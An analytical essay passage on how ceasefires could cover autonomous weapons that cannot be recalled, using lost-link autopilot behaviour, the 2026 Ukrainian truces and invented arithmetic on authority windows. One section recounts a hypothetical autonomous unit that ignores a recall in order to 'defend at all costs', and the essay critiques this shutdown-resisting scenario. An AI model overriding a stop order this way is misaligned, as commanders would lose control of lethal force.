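On the other hand, a ceasefire is much easier to foresee than the course of an illness. A commander can't predict when the fighting will stop, but he knows that it might, and can decide in advance what the weapon should do if the news can't reach it. Bathurst did this for Pakenham in 1814 by specifying what would end Pakenham's authority to fight. Devitt's outline doesn't provide for cancelling the directive, though it would at least expire after the specified period. Petraeus and Flanagan come closer to what Bathurst did, since they want commanders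 to set time limits and "abort criteria" in advance and to plan for losing contact.

### Which of the five failures can a machine repeat?

A stop order can fail because nobody sends it, and a machine is no better protected against this than a soldier. It may be worse off, depending on how its software defines lost contact. ArduPilot's response to losing the ground station stays inactive if no ground station ever connected, so it will not send home a drone launched without a link, however long the drone goes without contact.

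The most common danger is probably that an order is sent but never arrives. Jamming can block it, and a weapon designed to work without a link may have no receiver. Cut-off units sometimes learned by accident that their war had ended. Lettow-Vorbeck's men captured a despatch rider in 1918, and the *Shenandoah*'s crew stopped a ship to ask about the war. But a machine can receive an order only through the channels its designers gave it.

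A machine can also reject a genuine recall, because it left with the wrong codes rather than out of suspicion. It can obey a false command too. For a time, Secret's unit could send Russian drones a false command to reconnect to their operator. The drones dropped the real connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. A suspicious human pilot might have questioned the timing of the order.

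A machine can also misread a recall as compatible with its old mission, but not in the way a person would. Suppose a ceasefire covers everything north of a river, and headquarters orders every weapon there to stop. A drone north of the river whose navigation is off by two kilometres may calculate that it is south of the river and keep attacking. It would have authenticated the order and its software would have applied it correctly, but using the wrong location.

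Refusing an understood order is the failure that today's autopilots are least likely to repeat, because they have none of the shame or fear that kept Yokoi in hiding and sent Schaeffer to Argentina. But the people around them can still refuse. An officer who wants the war to continue can disable the lost-link response before launch, which both PX4 and ArduPilot allow.

Cut-off soldiers sometimes worked out that a war was over before anyone ordered them to stop. About forty Japanese soldiers on Lubang did so and surrendered in 1946. A person may notice that the guns have been quiet for a week, that people are repairing their roofs, or that enemy soldiers are walking about in the open. Software that searches video for tanks will find them just as easily after their crews have stopped fighting.

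Jules Hurst makes this point more generally in a guide to AI that the Modern War Institute included in its 2025 collection. Hurst argues that a human driver who hits a pedestrian stops at once, but a self-driving car might keep going, because an algorithm lacks the context to detect its mistake unless someone has trained it to. This is less true of the largest AI models of 2026, which can interpret many scenes that nobody specifically trained them on. Those models are far too big to run on a $100 board, but a smaller one might be trained to recognize a few signs of peace.

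A weapon that responds to signs of peace may not be desirable, because an enemy who knew the signs could stage them in the middle of a battle, for example by flying white flags over their guns. Designers would then have to make the weapon require stronger evidence, and it could end up failing to respond to real signs of peace.

### A unit told to defend at all costs

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) describe a hypothetical autonomous unit that commanders try to recall after the situation calms down. Its software treats the recall as contradicting its objective to "defend at all costs", so the unit keeps operating and may make the conflict worse. They call this the "stop button problem".

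This scenario is invented. Colijn and Podar describe no weapon that has behaved this way, even in an experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, they state flatly that AI "resists shutdown" and conclude that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons. The scenario only shows how such a failure might happen, so it can't support a claim that strong.

A drone could put its mission ahead of a recall only if it received the recall, in which case it would not be cut off, and if its software weighed the two and ranked the mission higher. Ordinary autopilots don't work like this. When a pilot selects "return", the aircraft switches to that mode without checking whether the mission is finished. If several emergency responses apply at once, the PX4 autopilot follows a fixed rule and takes the most severe one.

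The scenario becomes more plausible if armies let AI systems interpret orders in ordinary language and plan their own actions. Such a system would need a way to settle conflicts between instructions, and "at all costs" sounds like it puts one order above all others. A human officer would usually understand that the phrase refers to losses in battle and that his commander can still change the order. Designers could avoid relying on the AI to understand this by keeping the recall outside the planning software. A separate circuit could cut power to the weapon's firing system when a valid recall arrives, whatever the planner had calculated.

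### How long can a machine go on?

Running out of fuel is a crude form of expiring authority. Nobody can extend the limit by radio, and it applies even if the software fails. A weapon in the air when a ceasefire begins can violate it only until its fuel or battery runs out. For most drones, that is a short time. Small battery-powered ones fly for minutes, so nearly all of those in the air at any moment would be down within the hour.

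Long-range drones can stay in the air much longer. In November 2026, Ukrainian drones hit a target almost 3,000 km away, according to Kryzhanivska. She also mentions the Zozulya, a Ukrainian attack drone with a range of 1,600 km. Their flight times are estimated here using assumed speeds of 120 and 180 km/h. The higher speed is roughly that of a propeller-driven Shahed.

| Weapon | How long it could go on | Basis |
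|---|---|---|
| Zozulya attack drone | 9–13 hours | 1,600 km at 180 or 120 km/h |
| Drone flying 3,000 km | 17–25 hours | 3,000 km at 180 or 120 km/h |
| Undersea vehicle | About 4 weeks | An imagined patrol of 2,000 nautical miles at 3 knots |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | 30 days for most, up to 120 days for nearly all the rest | Limits in Amended Protocol II |
| Moored sea mine | Possibly years | No fixed time limit in the 1907 convention |

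The undersea estimate is based on Devitt's description of vehicles that cross the deep ocean at a few knots. It is a minimum, because a vehicle that waits on the seabed uses less power and could stay out for months.

A small drone can also last much longer if it lands and waits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its battery holds 100 watt-hours and that flying takes 200 watts. In continuous flight the battery is empty after half an hour. On the ground with its motors off, a simple sensor might need only 0.05 watts:

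50 watt-hours ÷ 0.05 watts = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks

That uses half the charge and leaves enough for a 15-minute attack. The drone could therefore still attack up to 30 minutes after a ceasefire began if it was already flying, or up to six weeks after if it was lying beside a road.

A weapon's response to a lost link therefore matters most for the slowest and quietest weapons. A small drone that keeps flying its mission after losing its link will soon run out of battery. A mine, an undersea vehicle or a drone waiting in the grass may have enough power to stay active through a two-week ceasefire like Iran's, so only a recall or a built-in time limit could stop it during that time.

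## How could a ceasefire cover autonomous weapons already in the field?

A ceasefire can't stop a weapon that nobody can reach, but negotiators can agree in advance when its authority to attack will end, where it may still attack until then, and how both sides will respond if it does. If the weapons will time out within hours, it is usually worth starting the ceasefire slightly later, after they have timed out. If some weapons are authorized to attack for days, it is better to stop all other fighting on time and set a later deadline for those few.

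### Three truces in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine tried several short truces in 2026, including one at Easter. Of the three in the table, only the smallest held.

| Truce | Announced | Stated period (Kyiv time where hours are given) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole front, May | 8 May | 9 to 11 May | Each side accused the other of attacks |
| Whole front, September | Evening of 4 September, by Ukrainian sources only | Midnight at the start of 5 September to 11:59 p.m. on 8 September | It never took hold |
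| Around Oleshky | Evening of 23 October | 3 a.m. on 27 October to 10:59 p.m. on 1 November | Neither side reported a breach |

The May truce was an American attempt to get Russia and Ukraine to stop fighting at the same time. Earlier that week each had declared its own ceasefire, and both collapsed almost at once (Höller, 2026, *Dueling Victory Day ceasefires for war in Ukraine collapse almost immediately*). *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire* (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026) reports that by 11 May Russia said it had counted 23,802 Ukrainian violations, or about 330 an hour even if spread over three full days. Ukraine reported Russian attack drones and artillery fire, and counted 180 clashes in 24 hours, a figure that can't be compared with Russia's count of violations.

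President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had held back from large air and missile attacks. The truce may have done more to limit the raids that senior commanders plan than the drone attacks that front-line units carry out.

In September, Ukrainian troops reportedly received orders to hold their fire for four days except in response to Russian actions, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Ordered to Observe a Ceasefire Until September 8* (2026). Russia had not agreed to do the same, and after midnight it attacked with jet-powered drones and ballistic missiles. Later that day the Ukrainian military said that a ceasefire could not be one-sided and that its operations were continuing in full, according to Militarnyi's *Ceasefire on Front Lines Not in Effect* (2026). A unit that received the first order and then lost contact would have had the opposite of Onoda's problem, holding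 its fire while the war went on.

Oleshky is a town on the Russian-held bank of the Dnipro, opposite the city of Kherson. Melania Trump, the US first lady, mediated a local truce there so that aid could come in and residents could leave. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 18, 2025* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organization, describes an earlier local ceasefire for repairs to a nuclear plant's power line, though the White House called the Oleshky truce the first of its kind.

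According to the Ukrainian news site DSnews.ua, both general staffs announced the truce on the evening of 23 October, giving troops a little over three days' notice. Russia accused Ukraine of attacking Oleshky with artillery and drones in the last days before the truce (The Moscow Times' *Russia Accuses Ukraine of Launching Strikes Against Oleshky Ahead of Ceasefire* (2026)). Meduza's *Ukraine says ceasefire in Oleshky will last until November 1* (2026) gives the truce's end time as 10:59 p.m., presumably because that is 11:59 p.m. in Moscow.

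During the Oleshky ceasefire, Kherson had two days without drones or shelling (Lastovyria and Khelemendyk, 2026, *Russia's longest ceasefire or Putin’s PR stunt?*). But the truce covered only a small area, and on 29 October a Russian drone attack killed people at the railway station in Dnipro (Taradiuk, 2026, *'They know exactly what they're doing'*). By the end of the first day, the zone had grown to protect aid convoys (Murdoch, 2026, *Oleshky ceasefire expands beyond occupied town as truce holds without reported violations*). A drone that had lost contact that morning would have had only the old boundary.

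Each side named one person to answer for compliance, and their representatives stayed in direct contact throughout the first hour, according to 24 Канал. A joint document also banned moving military equipment. But David Arakhamia, one of Ukraine's negotiators, told reporters that they had forgotten to set up any way to check incidents for the first 24 hours. They then let each side keep two observation drones in the air to collect video evidence, 24 Канал reports.

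When the truce began, the two sides had not disclosed its security guarantees or how they would respond to violations, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. So it is unclear whether they had made any agreement about attack drones already waiting on the ground.

Nobody can recall mines, so Russian forces had to clear them from the roads into Oleshky during the six-day truce there. This took until 29 October, about halfway through the truce, according to Altman (2026) in *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky*.

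### A hypothetical ceasefire at noon

Suppose two countries sign an agreement at 8 a.m. on 1 June and set the ceasefire for noon. Each has short-range drones with one hour of authority, long-range munitions with six hours, and undersea vehicles with ten days. A weapon that received a renewal just before the signing and then lost contact could keep attacking until 9 a.m., 2 p.m. or 8 a.m. on 11 June, depending on its class.

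The number of weapons in the air at any moment is roughly:

launches per hour × hours each one flies

ABC News' *Ukraine scales up drone attacks in Moscow, across Russia to record highs* (2026) reports that Russia claimed to have shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May, or about 12.7 an hour. If each flew for six hours, about 76 were in the air at a time. The true number could be higher, because some drones got through, or lower, if Russia exaggerated. In the example, each country has 80 long-range munitions in the air, 100 short-range drones and ten undersea vehicles. All the numbers in the example are invented.

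The two governments could stagger the start of the ceasefire or delay it until every weapon has timed out. For the munitions, a delay means starting at 2 p.m. instead of noon. If the war kills 100 people a day, about eight more people would die in those two hours, but that seems justified to ensure that no munition is still authorized to attack when the ceasefire begins.

Waiting for the undersea vehicles would delay the ceasefire by nearly ten days, and about 980 more people would die. If each vehicle has a 10% chance of attacking something in that time, the delay would prevent about two late attacks on average, one by each side. It would save lives overall only if each of those attacks would have killed nearly 500 people.

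Staggered deadlines are better. Weapons that can be contacted would stop at noon, and later deadlines would apply only to those out of contact. These deadlines would determine whether a late attack broke the ceasefire, unlike the Treaty of Ghent's regional time limits, which settled who kept a captured ship. The main drawback is that part of the sea would stay dangerous until 11 June, so merchant ships would have to avoid it or stay in port.

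Staggering doesn't work for a truce as short as the Ukrainian ones. The Oleshky truce lasted 140 hours, while a ten-day authority lasts 240. Even with three days' notice, a vehicle that lost contact just after the announcement could have kept attacking until about a day after the truce ended.

From 8 a.m., before the ceasefire, both headquarters send only renewals that expire by noon. If they kept sending full renewals until noon, the last weapons would time out at 1 p.m., 6 p.m. or noon on 11 June, depending on how long their renewals last.

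Each side gives up little by ending renewals at noon for short-range drones. But a munition launched at 10 a.m. at a target four hours away would lose its authority in flight, so each side has to give up some long-range attacks during the morning. Four hours' notice is almost useless for undersea vehicles, because a commander would have to start shortening their authority ten days earlier, when the talks might still fail.

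The chosen hour also must not be moved earlier once it is set. The White House had announced that the Oleshky truce would start on 29 October, but it began on 27 October. A weapon loaded with the later date and then cut off could have kept fighting for two days after the truce began.

**Each side can send the recall by several routes**, using radio, satellite, and sound under water. It can also ask the enemy to stop jamming the recall frequencies at noon, which would give the last munitions two hours to receive the order. But each side would have to reveal those frequencies, and an operator could use a clear channel to guide a weapon instead of recalling it.

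Suppose the recall misses 10% of the drones, 20% of the munitions and 60% of the undersea vehicles, and the ceasefire starts at noon:

| Class | In the field at 8 a.m. | Missed by the recall | Authority ends by | Could attack after noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | 100 | 10 | 9 a.m. | 0 |
| Long-range munitions | 80 | 16 | 2 p.m. | Up to 16 |
| Undersea vehicles | 10 | 6 | 8 a.m. on 11 June | Up to 6 |

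**Declaring missing weapons.** At noon each side tells the other how many weapons it can't account for, which area they are in and when their authority ends. This gives up some secrecy, but it lets the other side keep people out of the area and leave its air defences on. Shooting down a declared weapon should not count as a breach of the ceasefire.

A ceasefire could require an undersea vehicle to surface, show a light and broadcast its position when it receives the recall or its authority ends, much as German submarines had to do in 1945. The enemy could then count the vehicles. But a vehicle on the surface is easy to capture and take apart, so its owner may refuse the requirement unless a neutral country collects the vehicle.

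**Agree how to treat a late attack.** If six vehicles are missing and each has an independent 10% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

If a single late attack ended the ceasefire, the ceasefire would have almost an even chance of failing without either government wanting it to. The chance of three or more late attacks is only 1.6%, so the agreement could treat one or two within the declared area and period as accidents, with compensation, and a third as grounds for ending the ceasefire. This arrangement would be hardest on the victims of those accidents, whose government would have agreed not to retaliate for them.

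An order to fire only in response, like Ukraine's in September, would be risky for autonomous weapons. If they returned fire automatically, one stray munition could set off an exchange before anyone had identified it. A person should have to call the other side on a direct line and then approve any return fire. Such contact would have to be constant until 11 June here, whereas at Oleshky it was constant only for the first hour.

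### Would a declaration reveal military secrets?

Declaring the missing vehicles would reveal some military secrets, but not necessarily the most important ones. Suppose six undersea vehicles are missing somewhere in a square of sea 200 nautical miles on each side. That is 40,000 square nautical miles, or about 6,700 for each vehicle. A shipping company could use this information to avoid the area, but it would give little help to a navy hunting for the vehicles. The number of vehicles is more sensitive, because the enemy may not have known that there were any.

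Each side could keep the details secret unless an attack happens. At noon it would write a separate entry for each missing weapon, with its serial number, area, last contact and end time. It would add a long random number to each entry, run the result through a standard mathematical function and give the enemy only the short code this produces. The enemy couldn't work out the entry from the code. If a weapon attacked, its owner could reveal that one entry, and the enemy could check that it produces the same code, which it wouldn't if the owner had changed the entry since noon.

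This still reveals the number of entries. A neutral mediator could hold the codes and confirm only that the total is below an agreed limit, if both sides trust the mediator not to leak the total.

### Could a deliberate attack pass as a stray?

An agreement that forgives accidents gives both sides a reason to stage them. Sealed entries would make it hard to invent an excuse afterwards, because the weapon would have to match an entry written before the attack. If investigators can find the wreckage, they could check its serial number against the entry.

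A dishonest government could list vehicles that don't exist or that it can still reach, then attack on the fifth day and blame lost contact. The agreement could require each side to present every listed vehicle after its authority ends, which would expose some invented entries. But an honest government might also be unable to present a vehicle, because some sink.

It would be even harder to catch a commander who sends out extra vehicles just before 8 a.m. because he knows that nobody will be able to recall them. Every entry would be true, and the attacks would be accidents in the sense that nobody could stop them. Limiting the number of entries would help. So would making the owner pay for every late attack, whatever the reason, though a government might be willing to pay for sinking a merchant ship if its vehicles had also sunk a cruiser.

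The limit on attacks is therefore the main protection. It can't prevent a deliberate attack, but it keeps such attacks few enough that restarting the war to punish them would usually do more harm than the attacks themselves.

### Rearming at Oleshky

A side that lets its weapons' authority lapse may find that the enemy has used the truce to rearm. Zoria (2026), in *Russia may use the Oleshky truce to rebuild its forces, ISW warns*, reported during the truce that the Institute for the Study of War had warned of this. The day after the truce ended, Ukraine's General Staff said Russia had rotated its troops, strengthened positions, brought in ammunition and put up more anti-drone nets over supply roads. Rushton (2026), in *Russia exploits ceasefire to mask military movements, General Staff says*, reported that Sky News had broadcast Ukrainian drone footage of heavy armoured and supply vehicles.

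Oleksandr Prokudin, the governor of the Kherson region, said Russia had restored almost everything Ukraine had spent about a year destroying. He said Russia was attacking with 700 to 800 drones a day and that he expected more.

The Kremlin said it assumed that Ukrainian troops had regrouped too, according to The Moscow Times' *Oleshky Ceasefire and Aid Operation End Without Any Violations, Lantratova Says* (2026). Arakhamia thought the truth was probably somewhere in between, and that any regrouping had not damaged Ukraine's positions. Having helped negotiate the truce, he had a reason to play the problem down, while Prokudin had a reason to stress it. The footage makes it hard to believe that Russia moved nothing.

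If Russia did move heavy vehicles into the zone, it broke the ban in the joint document. Yet neither side reported a violation while the truce lasted. They may have counted only shooting as a violation, or Ukraine may have kept quiet until the evacuation was over.

Ukraine was especially exposed because it had been using drones to keep Russian troops out of the area. Altman, citing the Kyiv Post, writes that the drones had driven most of the troops out of Oleshky and a wide area up to 30 km behind the lines. Drones can't keep troops out if a truce forbids them to attack, whereas infantry can hold ground during a truce by staying where they are.

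This happens whether drones stop because someone orders them to or because their authority lapses. Expiring authority adds little to the danger for weapons still in contact, since a commander can renew it within minutes if the truce collapses. But undersea vehicles that have surfaced and gone home may need days to get back into position.

One remedy is to withdraw authority to attack but let drones keep watching. At Oleshky the observation drones came a day late, and drones that only film a convoy cannot stop it. The agreement would also have to specify what happens when drones spot a convoy, for example that the truce lapses in 12 hours unless the vehicles leave. A short truce also limits the damage. The Oleshky truce could be extended only if both sides agreed, so neither had to hold back for more than six days.

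Ukrainian officials hope Oleshky can be a model for wider truces (Raufoglu, *Ukraine Hopes Oleshky Can Serve As Model For Wider Truce*). The news agency UNN reports that the Ukrainian, American and Russian militaries have since drawn up a document on monitoring a truce and recording violations, which Ukraine plans to test during another humanitarian mission.
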